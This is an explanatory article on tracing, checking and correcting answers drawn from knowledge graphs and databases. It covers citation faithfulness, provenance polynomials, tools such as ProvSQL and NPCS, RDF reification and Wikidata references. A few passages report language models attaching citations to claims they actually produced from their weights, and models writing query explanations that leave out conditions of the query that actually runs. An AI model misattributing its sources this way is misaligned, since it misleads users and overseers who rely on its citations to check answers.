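# Provenance and auditability of answers drawn from knowledge graphs and databases

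## What does it take to trace, check and correct an answer?

The provenance of an answer is the record of where it came from and what process produced it. An answer is auditable when someone who had no part in producing it can use that record to reconstruct it and look for mistakes. Language models complicate both because they can produce the same sentence in several ways that leave very different records. A model may draw on its training, on documents found by a search, or on a structured store of facts such as a database or a knowledge graph.

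Developers often recommend knowledge graphs and databases for their auditability. *KBQA-R1* (2025), which describes a way of training models to query a knowledge base, gives more reliable and auditable answers as the intended benefit. It also warns that fluent answers from structured data can look authoritative when the underlying records are incomplete or skewed. This can happen even in a system whose answers are auditable.

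### One question, four ways of answering it

*Large Language Models, Knowledge Graphs and Search Engines* (Hogan, Vrandečić and colleagues, 2025) reproduces three language models' answers to the question of which winners of the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science, were born in Latin America. The only correct answer is Manuel Blum, who was born in Caracas. One model added a man who never won the award. Another added Silvio Micali, a real winner, but in the same reply gave his country of birth as Italy. The third found nobody. Those models are old now, and their mistakes matter less here than the fact that each left the reader with only a few lines of confident prose.

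Such replies rest on parametric knowledge, which is what a model can say from its weights alone. The weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusts. These replies don't point to a document, so a reader trying to trace the Micali mistake has no source to start from. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis and Perez, 2020) lists provenance and keeping a model's knowledge up to date among the open research problems for models of this kind.

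That paper introduced retrieval-augmented generation. In the form usually used today, software finds passages relevant to the question and adds them to the model's prompt, and the model then writes an answer, often with citations. The reader can now open the passages, though they may not help much. When Hogan and colleagues asked a system with web search for Fellows of the ACM, a computing society, born in Latin America, the reply opened with a note that it had searched five sites. It then named three people, none of them on the society's official list. The note shows that a search took place, but not whether any page supports the names.

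The passages can also be facts from a knowledge graph or database. *Knowledge Graphs* (2020) defines a knowledge graph as a graph whose nodes stand for entities and whose edges stand for relations between them. Each stored fact is called a statement. In RDF, the web's standard format for such graphs, a statement is a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Manuel Blum, born in, Caracas). A row in an ordinary database table serves the same purpose. A system can fetch the triples about Blum, paste them into the prompt and have the model write the answer. The reader then gets short statements that are easy to identify and check one by one. But the model still composed the answer, and it may not have used any of the triples.

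With an executed query, a database engine finds the answer and no model needs to compose it. A query is a formal request. For tables the standard language is SQL; for RDF graphs it is SPARQL, which Dublin Core, a body that maintains metadata standards, describes as SQL's equivalent. A simplified SPARQL query for the Turing Award question looks like this:

```
SELECT ?person
WHERE { ?person :won :TuringAward .
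        ?person :bornIn/:partOf* :LatinAmerica }
```

The question mark makes "person" a blank for the engine to fill. The second line of the pattern matches one "born in" link followed by any number of "part of" links. In a toy graph from Hogan and colleagues, such a path leads from Blum to Caracas to Venezuela to Latin America, so the engine returns Blum. An answer path is a chain like this, connecting the things named in the question to the answer. The reader can inspect the query, the result and the statements that matched, and can run the query again.

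A query engine returns everything in the store that matches, which may not be everything that is true. An example in W3C's *SPARQL 1.2 Query Language* (2026), a draft from the web's main standards body, lists e-mail addresses for three people but names for only two. A query for names and addresses returns two rows, and W3C shows the pair of triples behind each. The result leaves out the third person, whose address begins with "carol", and does not indicate that anyone is missing. A more careful design reports such gaps. In *OntoKG-EQ*, Nasir, Saeed and colleagues (2026) checked 533 English health-care providers against a 92% threshold for treatment waiting times. Their system reported that 91 met it, 441 did not, and one had no available figures. The system did not treat the missing figures as zero.

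Systems can switch between these ways of answering with little notice. In *KG2Code* (2026), a model writes code that runs over a graph, and a successful run returns a "hard" answer. If the code fails, the system takes a "soft" answer from the natural-language comments the model wrote in the code. Unless the system labels the two, a reader cannot tell a database result from the model's own text.

Lunyakin (2026), in *Auditable by Construction*, asked one small model 145 questions about company filings under several of these arrangements. The model got 4.1% right and cited nothing when it relied on its weights alone. It got 11.7% right with keyword search over text and 11.0% with the most elaborate graph retrieval, a difference well within chance. Graph retrieval modestly improved the citations, whose overlap with the correct sources scored 0.515 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.463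 for keyword search. About 17% of what keyword search retrieved concerned the wrong company. The graph retrieved no such material because its software forbade crossing from one company to another, a rule that a text index with company labels could presumably enforce too. All the systems drew on a pool of just 189 pre-selected records, which makes retrieval easy.

### Four properties that come apart

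People use "auditable" and "grounded" for several properties at once, and an answer can have some of them without the others.

Traceability means that a reader can get from a claim to recorded evidence. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, measure it as coverage, the share of all claims that have a complete path back to sources. They add the condition that checking a claim should take far less work than producing it. By their definition, a system is not auditable if a reviewer has to rebuild the reasoning from activity logs.

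Support means that the evidence shown implies the claim. The usual test, from Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, is whether a person can sensibly say "According to P, s", where P is the source and s is the claim. A stricter test for graphs is entailment, where one set of statements entails another if every arrangement of the world that makes the first true also makes the second true. Rasheed and colleagues also measure support, as the share of citations whose source implies the claim strongly enough to pass a chosen threshold. They keep it separate from coverage because a citation can resolve to a real paper that does not support the sentence it follows.

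*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example of the difference between a traceable claim and a supported one. A system answers that the capital of Germany is Berlin. One retrieved document states this, and another describes Berlin's night-life. If the system cites the night-life document, the claim is traceable because the link works and the document mentions Berlin, but the document doesn't support the claim.

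A system that cites the right document may have read the answer there, or it may have produced "Berlin" from its weights and then picked a document that agreed. The output and its support are identical in both cases, but the citation is faithful only in the first, because faithfulness requires that the evidence shown actually produced the answer. Wallat and colleagues also require a faithful citation to be correct, but it is simpler to use the causal condition alone. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) makes the same distinction between sources that corroborate an output and sources that contributed to it, which in that paper are mostly training data.

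A citation doesn't show whether a model took a claim from the retrieved passages or from its weights, but an experiment can. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) used questions whose answers contained a value, typically a date, that also appeared in the retrieved passages. The researchers replaced that value with a false one throughout the passages and asked again. If the model now gave the false value, it had relied on the passages; if it repeated the original, it had relied on its weights. Across six small open models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims that the test could classify came from the weights. In the four larger models, nearly all of the claims from the weights still carried citations. Software that scores whether a passage implies a claim did no better than chance at distinguishing these claims from those that relied on the passages.

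The exact percentages deserve some caution. For one of the models, the share was 4.6% when the false date was two to five years off and 16.3% when it was more than a century off. The test therefore partly measures how odd a passage has to look before a model answers from memory instead.

An engine executing a query can compute only from stored statements, which protects the result but not the explanation delivered with it. Often, a separate piece of software produces that explanation by selecting statements from the graph. Nasir and colleagues reran 21 findings about share prices and found two whose explanations left out the trading-volume figures that had determined them. The figures were in the graph and the findings followed from them, but a reader who had only the explanation could not have confirmed either finding.

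The last property is correctability, which Hogan and colleagues call refinability. It means that a person can repair a wrong answer by changing what produced it. In a graph, someone with permission to edit can fix the bad statement, and the next run of the query will use the corrected one. A model's weights contain no such statement to edit. The roundabout method is to find the texts in the training data that caused the error, change them and train the model again, but even this isn't guaranteed to work. A perfectly traceable answer may also be impossible for a reader to correct, for instance when the reader finds the faulty row but has no permission to change it. Correctability also depends on faithfulness, because editing the cited document won't change the answer "Berlin" if that answer came from the model's weights.

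An answer can be traceable, supported, faithful and easy to correct, and still be false. W3C's *RDF 1.2 Concepts and Abstract Data Model* (2026) defines an asserted triple as a claim that the relationship holds, and claims can be false. Some of the share-price figures that Nasir and colleagues use trace to particular spreadsheet cells, but those cells contain demonstration data that nobody has authenticated as market returns, so an answer computed from them could be wrong about the market.

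### The chain behind an answer

A full trace of a structured answer runs from the user's question to the query, its result, the stored statements behind that result, and the outside source attached to each statement, called its reference. If a model puts the result into words, the trace also includes the link between the result and the sentence the user reads.

Errors are easy to miss even in the first step, turning a question into a query. *A Human-in-the-Loop, LLM-Centered Architecture for Knowledge-Graph Question Answering* (2026) has a model translate questions into Cypher, a graph query language, and explain each query in a sentence so that users can amend it. Several of the models it tested repeatedly left explicit years out of the explanations, so a user could approve an explanation that doesn't match the query that runs.

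Tracing an answer also requires a record of the data the query ran on. An RDF graph is a static snapshot, so adding or removing a single triple produces a different graph, and the same query can return different results a few days later.

| Link | What the record must hold | The question that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| Question to query | The user's wording and the exact query that ran | Can a query run correctly and still give the wrong answer? |
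| Query to result | The result and the snapshot of the data behind it | What happens when a stored fact is wrong or out of date? |
| Result to statements | An identifier for each statement behind each row | How does a database record where a result came from? |
| Statement to outside source | The reference, precise enough to look up | Can a reader follow a stored fact back to its source? |
| Result or path to answer text | What the model received and what it wrote | Does the answer really depend on the path shown? |

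Other questions concern the chain as a whole. One is how much harder it is to trace answers that come from retrieved text, which has passages where a graph has statements, or from a model's weights, which leave almost no chain to follow. Another is whether people notice an error when they see a query, a path or a citation, since a complete record does little good if they miss it. Correcting a statement reverses the tracing, because it requires finding every answer that used the statement, and some of those answers may be impossible to reach. Someone overseeing a model has to trace, check and correct many answers at once, with whatever records the system kept.

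An invented example with four statements is small enough to follow by eye through all of these links:

- s1: Riverside Plant, operated by, Acme
- s2: Acme, based in, Norway
- s3: Riverside Plant, owned by, Borea
- s4: Borea, based in, Norway

The question is where the companies that operate or own the plant are based.

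## How does a database record where a result came from?

An engine that runs the Riverside question returns one row, Norway. The row does not show which of the four statements produced it. To make the result traceable, the database has to keep extra information with it. *Provenance in Databases* (Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan, 2009) surveys and compares several kinds of this information that researchers have defined.

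### Lineage, why, where and how

The lineage of a result is the set of all stored statements that contributed to it. Cui and colleagues were among the first to define it formally. The lineage of the result Norway is {s1, s2, s3, s4}. A reader who has only this set can't tell that s1 and s2 are enough on their own, and might think that a mistake in s3 would undermine the answer.

Buneman, Khanna and Tan addressed this in 2001 with why-provenance, which keeps the statements in separate groups. Each group, called a witness, is a set of statements sufficient to produce the result. The why-provenance of Norway is {{s1, s2}, {s3, s4}}. Adding irrelevant statements to a witness gives another witness, so a full list could be enormous. Why-provenance therefore includes only the witnesses that follow from the structure of the query.

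The same three researchers introduced where-provenance, which records the cells a value was copied from. The where-provenance of "Norway" is the last position of s2 and of s4. It leaves out s1 and s3, although both helped to make Norway an answer. An editor can use where-provenance to fix a misspelled country name, but it doesn't explain how Norway is connected to the plant.

How-provenance also records how the statements combined, using a provenance polynomial in which multiplication means "used together" and addition means "alternative derivation". For Norway the polynomial is s1·s2 + s3·s4, which contains the same information as the why-provenance, but in other cases the polynomial contains more. Cheney and colleagues use a travel database in which t1 gives the home city and phone number of an agency called BayTours, and t3 lists its cable-car tour in San Francisco. A query returns cities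 with tours and the agencies' phone numbers, on the assumption that every agency runs tours in its home city. The why-provenance of the San Francisco row is {{t1}, {t1, t3}}, and its polynomial is t1² + t1·t3. Only the polynomial shows that one derivation used t1 twice, once for the city and once for the phone number.

### Calculating the polynomial

Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen discovered that one set of rules generates why-provenance and several other kinds of annotation. They published it as *Provenance Semirings* (2007). The engine first labels every stored statement with its own identifier. It then calculates a label for each new row as it runs the query:

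- A statement that is absent has the label 0.
- When the query joins two rows, the engine multiplies their labels.
- When a union produces the same row from two places, the engine adds the labels.
- When a projection drops columns and leaves identical rows, the engine merges the rows and adds their labels.
- A filter leaves the labels of the rows that pass it unchanged.

In SPARQL, the Riverside question looks like this:

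```
SELECT DISTINCT ?country
WHERE { { :RiversidePlant :operatedBy ?company }
        UNION
        { :RiversidePlant :ownedBy ?company }
        ?company :basedIn ?country }
```

The labels build up step by step:

| Step | Rows | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Match "operated by" | Acme | s1 |
| Match "owned by" | Borea | s3 |
| Take the union | Acme; Borea | s1; s3 |
| Join with "based in" | Acme, Norway; Borea, Norway | s1·s2; s3·s4 |
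| Keep only the country | Norway | s1·s2 + s3·s4 |

If a fifth statement, s5, recorded that Acme also owned the plant, the union would merge two rows for Acme into one with the label s1 + s5. The join would then give Acme's row the label (s1 + s5)·s2.

These rules work for any kind of label whose addition and multiplication obey a few laws. The order and grouping of terms don't matter, and multiplication distributes over addition. Adding 0 or multiplying by 1 changes nothing, and multiplying by 0 gives 0. Mathematicians call such a system, which doesn't need subtraction, a commutative semiring. The laws matter because a database engine often rearranges a query to run it faster. For Acme, it might join before the union instead of after it, which would give s1·s2 + s5·s2. By the distributive law, this equals (s1 + s5)·s2.

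Some changes to a query alter the polynomial even though they can never alter the answer. If the query had a redundant line, `?company :basedIn ?anywhere`, it would still return Norway, but the polynomial would become s1·s2² + s3·s4². Cheney and colleagues give similar examples for why- and where-provenance. Equivalent queries of this kind have the same set of minimal witnesses, the groups from which nothing can be removed. An auditor comparing two models that reached the same answer with differently written queries should therefore compare those groups rather than the raw polynomials.

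### One record, several uses

A user can answer several questions about a result from its polynomial by replacing the identifiers with values suited to each question and choosing a meaning for the two operations. In the table below, s1 is secret, s3 is restricted, and s2 and s4 are unclassified. Checking the four statements takes 5, 1, 2 and 1 minutes respectively.

| Question | Values | Multiplication | Addition | Calculation for Norway |
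|---|---|---|---|---|
| How many derivations are there? | 1 for each statement | multiply | add | 1·1 + 1·1 = 2 |
| Is Norway still an answer without s1? | true or false | and | or | (false and true) or (true and true) = true |
| What clearance does a reader need? | access levels | take the higher | take the lower | lower of secret and restricted = restricted |
| How quickly can someone check one full derivation? | minutes | add | take the smaller | smaller of 6 and 3 = 3 |

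Senellart (2017), in *Provenance and Probabilities in Relational Databases*, works through the clearance calculation for a fictitious intelligence agency. A query asks which cities have at least two employees. Paris has three, whose records are restricted, confidential and top secret. A reader with confidential clearance can learn that Paris qualifies, because the restricted and confidential records are enough to establish it. Statements can also carry probabilities, but the probability of a result is harder to calculate when its derivations share a statement, because those derivations aren't independent.

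*On the Impact of Provenance Semiring Theory* (Senellart, 2024) describes the theorem that makes this substitution reliable. Replacing the identifiers with values after the query has run gives the same result as labelling the statements with those values before running it. The theorem holds for every commutative semiring, so a system can compute the polynomial once and use it later for questions nobody had anticipated. However, no semiring produces where-provenance, which belongs to individual values instead of whole rows and has to point to both cells when a join matches two equal ones.

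### Software that keeps the record

A system can compute provenance eagerly, by carrying the labels along while the query runs, or lazily, when someone asks about a particular result. The lazy approach avoids computing provenance for answers that nobody questions, but it works only if the system still has the query and the data as they were when the query ran.

ProvSQL, an extension to the PostgreSQL database, uses the eager approach. It adds a column of random identifiers to each table the user wants to track, and then rewrites queries before PostgreSQL runs them. Suppose one table, `role`, holds s1 and s3, and another, `based_in`, holds s2 and s4. A user's query might be:

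```
SELECT DISTINCT b.country
FROM role r JOIN based_in b ON r.company = b.company
WHERE r.plant = 'Riverside Plant'
```

Following the pattern that Senellart gives, ProvSQL would turn it into something like this:

```
SELECT b.country,
       provenance_plus(ARRAY_AGG(
         provenance_times(r.provsql, b.provsql))) AS provsql
FROM role r JOIN based_in b ON r.company = b.company
WHERE r.plant = 'Riverside Plant'
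GROUP BY b.country
```

The result has the same row as before, plus a column that points to its provenance.

Sen, Maniu and Senellart (2025), in *ProvSQL*, measured the overhead of tracking provenance on databases of 1 to 10 gigabytes. Queries took about two to three times as long with provenance as without it, and the ratio stayed nearly constant as the data grew. The exception was a query with eight aggregates over the largest table, which ran out of memory on databases above 2 gigabytes. At 1 gigabyte, ProvSQL completed all 29 test queries, while GProM, another provenance system, completed 18. However, ProvSQL's developers assembled the test set themselves, drawing on an industry benchmark of 22 queries, of which only six ran unmodified on any system they tested.

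NPCS does a similar job for SPARQL, also by rewriting the query, so it can run on a graph server that somebody else operates without any change to the server's software. Each triple needs an identifier, which ordinary RDF doesn't provide, so the graph has to store its triples in one of several extended formats. *Native Provenance Computation for Federated and Non-Federated SPARQL Queries* (Asma, Hernández and colleagues, 2026) reports that provenance added 20–30% to query times on one commercial engine, GraphDB, and 25–50% on another, Stardog. NPCS was on average 25 times faster than its predecessor, SPARQLprov, which had to decode the provenance after the query finished. The percentage overheads can't be compared directly with ProvSQL's, because the engines, data and queries differ.

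A version of NPCS for queries spread over several servers also records which server supplied each statement. If two servers, y1 and y2, both hold the statement x3, the polynomial has a separate term for each server. With 200 servers, the average overhead was 10.3%, although some complex queries slowed down much more.

Nasir and colleagues independently tested the published NPCS software on their own graph. For 1,044 observations, each polynomial listed exactly the four expected statements, and for a larger pattern with 12 matches, each listed exactly the 15 expected statements. But when they added a numerical filter to the query, the rewritten version returned no rows, and they had to do the filtering separately.

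ProvSQL's developers spent two months comparing its output on thousands of real-world queries with PostgreSQL's, and ProvSQL's *Changelog* (2026) lists the wrong answers and crashes they fixed as a result. One fault affected views, which are saved queries that users can treat as tables. If someone defined a view before turning on tracking for its tables, ProvSQL answered queries on the view without provenance and gave no warning. Since October 2026, it has refused queries it can't track and given a reason, and it has warned users when it runs part of a query without tracking. These warnings matter a lot to auditors because a record with an unmarked gap looks the same as a complete one.

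### Totals, exclusions, loops and size

The rules above cover joins, unions, projections and filters. Many everyday questions need more than that.

A label on a result row can't show how a total depends on individual statements, because removing a statement may change the number without removing the row. Suppose the query asks how many of the companies that operate or own the plant are in Norway. The answer is 2, but without s1 it would be 1. The usual solution, which ProvSQL follows, attaches provenance to each contribution to the number: (s1·s2)⋆1 + (s3·s4)⋆1, where ⋆ links a contribution of 1 to the statements behind it. A total over a million rows can need a million such terms. *Computing How-Provenance for SPARQL Queries via Query Rewriting* (Hernández, Galárraga and Hose, 2021) introduced SPARQLprov, which doesn't cover aggregates.

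Queries with conditions on totals, such as one for countries with at least two such companies, are harder still. ProvSQL used to store the comparison as an unevaluated formula. In *Provenance of HAVING Queries in Semirings with Monus*, Sen, Karmakar and colleagues (2026) instead work out which combinations of statements would satisfy the condition. If the labels are true and false, Norway qualifies only when all four statements are present. They also verify the algebra with a proof checker and find errors in earlier publications, including the false claim that multiplication distributes over subtraction for provenance polynomials.

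Questions that exclude something require subtraction. Suppose a query asks which countries are home to an operator of the plant but not to an owner. Norway fails because Borea, an owner, is there too, and its provenance is s1·s2 ⊖ s3·s4. The symbol ⊖ stands for a limited form of subtraction called monus. With counts, monus stops at zero, so Norway gets max(0, 1 − 1) = 0. With truth values, it means "and not". An answer to such a query depends partly on statements being absent, so adding a statement can remove it. Senellart notes that some natural-looking algebraic laws fail once monus is allowed, so two very similar queries may have different provenance.

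Provenance is also harder to record for queries that follow a link any number of times, as the Turing Award query in the previous section did with `:partOf*` to get from a city to a continent. If the graph contains a loop, a path can go round it endlessly, and each lap counts as another derivation. *SPARQLcirc* (Wu, Hernández and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with drug interactions. The statement p1 links aspirin directly to warfarin, but warfarin also lies on a loop that leads back to aspirin, so the polynomial is the infinite series p1 + p1²·p6·p7·p8 + …. With truth values, the series reduces to p1, because every longer path also needs p1.

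NPCS doesn't support such queries, so it couldn't have produced provenance for the Turing Award answer. SPARQLcirc completed 35 of 45 of them on Wikidata, a public knowledge graph, with a median time of 3.4 seconds on GraphDB. In 2024 Senellart thought ProvSQL was unlikely to support recursive queries soon, but its October 2026 release handles them even on data with loops, by storing a set of equations instead of an endless formula.

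Polynomials can also become very large without any loops. The product (a1 + b1)·(a2 + b2)·…·(a20 + b20) contains 40 identifiers, but multiplying it out gives more than a million terms. ProvSQL and SPARQLcirc avoid this by storing a circuit, a network of additions and multiplications in which a shared part appears only once. SPARQLcirc builds one circuit for all the answers to a query, while NPCS writes a separate expression for each answer. Wu and colleagues used both methods to compute the probability of every answer and timed the whole process. On GraphDB, NPCS was faster on every query with fewer than 100 derivations, but SPARQLcirc typically took a little over half as long as NPCS on queries with 10,000 or more.

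A record that is stored efficiently can still be too long for a person to read. The largest circuit that Wu and colleagues built for the Wikidata path queries had 1.2 million nodes for 38,757 answers. ProvSQL's November 2026 release added a function that prints a long formula in small numbered pieces, so that a user can at least page through it.

### When the result is empty

Norway has a polynomial because the query returned it. Sweden is missing from the results, so its label is 0, which contains no identifiers for a reader to look up. To explain a missing answer, a system has to examine the derivations that failed. This kind of explanation is called why-not provenance.

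*PUG* (2018) presents a system that treats present and missing answers in the same way. For a missing answer, it tries every combination of values that could have produced it and marks the statements that each combination lacks. To explain why Sweden isn't an answer to the Riverside question, it could try each of the four names in the store, and Sweden itself, as the company. Each of these five could be the operator or the owner, which makes ten failed derivations. Two of them lack only one statement, that Acme is based in Sweden in one case and that Borea is in the other. The other eight lack more than one, such as the derivation in which Norway owns the plant and is based in Sweden.

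The list of failed derivations that explains a missing answer grows quickly on real data. *Approximate Summaries for Why and Why-not Provenance* (2020) uses a small sample of Airbnb listings in which a user wonders why there are no shared rooms. PUG's explanation consists of 2,160 failed derivations, so the paper proposes summarising them.

For queries without exclusions, *First-Order Provenance Games* (2013) proves that every failure can be traced to missing statements. But the fault may be in what the query requests, not in the data. *High-Level Why-Not Explanations using Ontologies* (2014) describes two earlier lines of research, one on finding changes to the data that would make the missing answer appear and the other on finding such changes to the query.

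Finding the step of the query that eliminated an expected answer can also help. Deutch, Frost and Gilad (2020), in *Explaining Natural Language Query Results*, give the example of a user who asks which organizations have authors with papers in database conferences after 2005. Tel Aviv University is missing from the results because someone entered the year of its papers as 2004 instead of 2014. A prototype finds that the date filter removed the university and highlights the words "after 2005" in the user's question, which suggests where to look. The method works less well when a join removed the answer, because the question may have no corresponding word to highlight.

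### Turning provenance into sentences

Most people who ask a question in English won't want to read provenance as a polynomial. Deutch and colleagues built NLProv, which turns provenance into sentences by reusing the wording of the question. It tracks which words of the question became which parts of the query and which stored values matched those parts, then replaces the words with those values. For the Riverside question, the first derivation might become "Norway is where Acme, which operates Riverside Plant, is based."

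An answer with hundreds of derivations would need hundreds of such sentences. NLProv shortens them by factorising, as when a·b + a·c becomes a·(b + c) in algebra. If one author wrote ten papers, the sentence names the author once and lists the papers. The grouping has to follow the grammar of the original question for the result to read as a sentence. Finding the shortest permitted version is computationally hard, so NLProv uses a fast method that may not find it. It can also replace a list with a count, producing summaries such as "Tova M. published 96 papers in 18 conferences".

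Deutch and colleagues tested these explanations on 22 people who weren't database experts, over 119 question-answering tasks. They rated each explanation from 1 to 5, and nobody gave a score below 3. In the main group of 15 people, summaries averaged 4.82 for being understandable and factorised sentences averaged 4.58. Participants also rated the summaries as slightly more detailed, 4.82 against 4.74, although summaries leave details out.

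That last result is a reason for caution. The study asked whether explanations seemed relevant, clear and detailed, but didn't test whether anyone could use them to spot a wrong answer. A summary that feels complete may discourage readers from looking at the individual statements, where a mistake would be visible. NLProv also doesn't handle totals or nested queries.

When the software matches words to the wrong parts of the query, it can produce nonsense such as "Tova M. is the organization of TAU", and the reader will know from the wording that something went wrong.

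### An exact record of the wrong query

When the software works correctly and covers the whole query, the polynomial contains every derivation that the query produced from the stored statements, and no others. This guarantee applies to the query that ran, which may not be the query the user needed.

Suppose a user asks only where the operator of Riverside Plant is based, and a model mistakenly queries `:ownedBy`. The engine returns Norway, with the polynomial s3·s4. The record is accurate and the answer happens to be true, but the query looked up Borea, the plant's owner, instead of Acme, its operator. If Borea moved to Denmark, the same query would give a false answer with an equally accurate record. No calculation on the polynomial can reveal the mistake, because the polynomial doesn't include the user's question. Nasir and colleagues therefore treat NPCS's output as evidence of what supported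 the query, and use separate rules to decide what the result means for their application.

A person could still catch the error by looking up statement s3 and noticing that it concerns ownership. They still wouldn't know who added the statement or on what evidence, because s3 is only an identifier in the polynomial.

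## Can a stored fact be followed back to its source?

To check statement s3, that Borea owns Riverside Plant, a reader needs its reference. A plain RDF triple has no room for one because the fact fills all three places. Another triple, such as (Borea, stated in, company register), would attach the register to the company instead of to the ownership claim.

### Attaching a source to one statement

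The usual solution, known as reification, is to give the statement a name of its own so that other triples can describe it. Hernández, Hogan and Krötzsch, in *Reifying RDF* (2015), compared four ways of doing this for Wikidata. If a company register is the source of s3, they work like this:

| Method | How the store records the source of s3 |
|---|---|
| Standard reification | It creates a node for the statement, uses separate triples to give the node's subject, relation and object, and attaches the register to the node. |
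| N-ary relation | It puts an "ownership" node between the plant and Borea, and attaches the register to that node. |
| Singleton property | It creates a version of "owned by" that only this statement uses, and attaches the register to it. |
| Named graph | It puts the triple in a small graph with its own name, and attaches the register to the name. |

Standard reification needs at least three triples to restate the fact before it can mention the source. RDF-star, which Olaf Hartig presented at a W3C workshop in 2019, is more direct because it lets one triple refer to another. The idea is now part of RDF 1.2, which W3C advanced to a late stage of standardisation in April 2026. In the new format, the reference for s3 takes two lines:

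```
:s3  rdf:reifies  <<( :RiversidePlant :ownedBy :Borea )>> ;
     :statedIn    :CompanyRegister .
```

The name s3 refers to one occurrence of the claim. If Borea's annual report also lists the plant, the store can create a second name for the same triple and attach the report to that name. Naming a triple doesn't assert it. W3C's tutorial uses the example of a moon made of cheese, which a graph can refer to without asserting. To assert the claim that s3 names, a store must also contain the ordinary triple.

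These formats provide a place for the source but no standard way to describe it. W3C's PROV vocabulary, published in 2013, has terms for things, the activities that produced them, and the people or software responsible. A store could use it to record that an import program derived s3 from the register on a particular date. *From OA colors to observable access states* (2026), a commentary on a catalogue of research papers, explains why such details matter. A licence that software reads in the metadata of a paper's page is different evidence from one it infers from the publisher's text.

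Many knowledge graphs don't keep a source for each statement. *Knowledge Graph Re-engineering Along the Ontological Continuum (extended version)* (2026) lists Wikidata, Google Data Commons and the protein database UniProt among those that do. It also lists nanopublications, small packages that store a claim, its source and its publication details separately. DBpedia, which draws on Wikipedia, and Bio2RDF, a collection of biological data, record origins only for whole datasets. With these two, a reader can trace a fact to its dataset but may then have to search all of it.

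### A Wikidata statement in full

Volunteers and their programs, called bots, maintain Wikidata. It uses the n-ary method, with PROV's "was derived from" as the link to a reference. In 2012 Vrandečić, who led its early development, discussed how it might record that Berlin had 3,499,879 inhabitants on 30 November 2011. He suggested Germany's statistical yearbook as a good source. Here is the statement in today's format, with readable names instead of Wikidata's numerical codes and an assumed rank:

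```
wd:Berlin  p:population  s:B1 .

s:B1       ps:population        3499879 ;
           pq:pointInTime       "2011-11-30" ;
           pq:method            wd:Extrapolation ;
           wikibase:rank        wikibase:NormalRank ;
           prov:wasDerivedFrom  ref:R1 .

ref:R1     pr:statedIn          wd:StatisticalYearbook2012 .

wd:Berlin  wdt:population       3499879 .
```

The node B1 stands for the statement. The lines that begin with `pq` are qualifiers, which help a reader interpret the number by giving its date and method of estimation. The reference R1 identifies the source. But editors sometimes name a source in a qualifier. *Understanding Wikidata Qualifiers* (2026) gives the example of a statement about average income in Albany, New Zealand, that names the 2018 census in a qualifier, where software that looked only at references would miss it.

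The last line repeats the fact as a direct triple, which, unlike the statement node, can't carry qualifiers or references (Nwachukwu, Meroño-Peñuela and Brandão, 2026, *SQuIREL*). Simple queries match these direct triples, so a polynomial for such a query would identify a triple with no source attached. To find the source, the reader would have to go back to the Berlin node, find the statement with the same value and follow it to R1. If two statements gave the same number for different dates, the direct triple wouldn't show which one it came from.

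A statement's rank, which editors can set to preferred, normal or deprecated, determines whether it has a direct triple. According to course notes from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, a query on direct triples returns only the preferred values if there are any, otherwise all the normal ones, and never the deprecated ones. If editors marked a newer population figure as preferred, simple queries would no longer return the 2011 figure, but B1 and its reference would remain in the graph.

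Even a perfect reference shows only who made a claim. Vitali and Pasqual (2026), in *Provenance-Enhanced Statements in Knowledge Graphs*, point out that an attribution and the claim it introduces can be true or false independently. For example, a graph can correctly record that Archbishop Ussher dated the creation of the Earth to 4004 BC, even though that date is wrong. Experts also disagree about some claims, such as whether Leonardo da Vinci or his pupils painted *Salvator Mundi*. Wikidata can store several attributions with their sources, but Vitali and Pasqual consider its ranks too coarse and informal to express how each claim relates to reality.

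### How many statements have a reference?

Hernández, Hogan and Krötzsch noted that about half of Wikidata's statements had a reference in 2015. *Assessing the Quality of Sources in Wikidata Across Languages* (Amaral, Piscopo and colleagues, 2021) examined a random fifth of Wikidata's items from April 2020 and found that 77% of their 196 million statements had at least one reference. *RQSS* (Hosseini Beghaeiraveri, Gray and McNeill) cites a count of more than 73% from August 2022, when Wikidata had over 1.7 billion statements. The 2020 and 2022 counts used different methods, so the lower figure isn't good evidence of a decline. Wikidata's policy also doesn't require references for some statements, including undisputed ones such as that Earth is a planet.

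Many statements share a reference. The birth and death dates of the painter Diego Velázquez link to the same reference record, which names a Spanish biographical dictionary. Amaral and colleagues found that one paper from an astronomical catalogue was the reference for more than 1.5 million statements.

Because statements can share a reference record, it is hard to work out how many rely on another wiki. Wikidata has two labels for facts imported from Wikipedia or its sister projects. Each appears on about 5% of reference records, and the two often appear together. But the share of statements could be quite different, since a single record of an import from the Cebuano-language Wikipedia supports more than 700,000 of them. In 2012 Vrandečić expected that Wikipedia would almost never be used as a source, because people wouldn't regard it as reliable. Nwachukwu and colleagues exclude these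 imports when they measure how well an item is referenced, because they consider the imports a violation of Wikidata's sourcing policy.

Biology and medicine dominate the rest. In *Assessing the Reliability and Scientific Rigor of References in Wikidata*, Schuster, Anjomshoaa and Polleres counted 65 million web addresses and nearly 30 million identifiers from PubMed, an index of biomedical papers, in Wikidata's references in September 2022. They suggest a bot may have added many of the PubMed identifiers. An overall figure for Wikidata may therefore be a poor guide to the references for other subjects, such as painters or power stations.

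### Do the cited pages support the statements?

In *Provenance Information in a Collaborative Knowledge Graph*, Piscopo, Kaffee and colleagues (2017) asked paid online workers to open cited pages and look for the facts. Amaral and colleagues also did this when they extended the study. In both studies, a reference is relevant if its page supports the statement, and authoritative if it has a suitable type of author and publisher, such as a government agency or a university. The authority test doesn't check whether the source is right.

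| | Piscopo and colleagues | Amaral and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the data | October 2016 | April 2020 |
| References assessed | 2,586 | 2,310 |
| Languages | English | Six, with 385 references each |
| Pages that didn't work | 7.5% | 13%, removed before the assessment |
| Relevant | 67% | 92% |
| Authoritative | 64% | 67% |

In the earlier study, 61% of the references were both relevant and authoritative.

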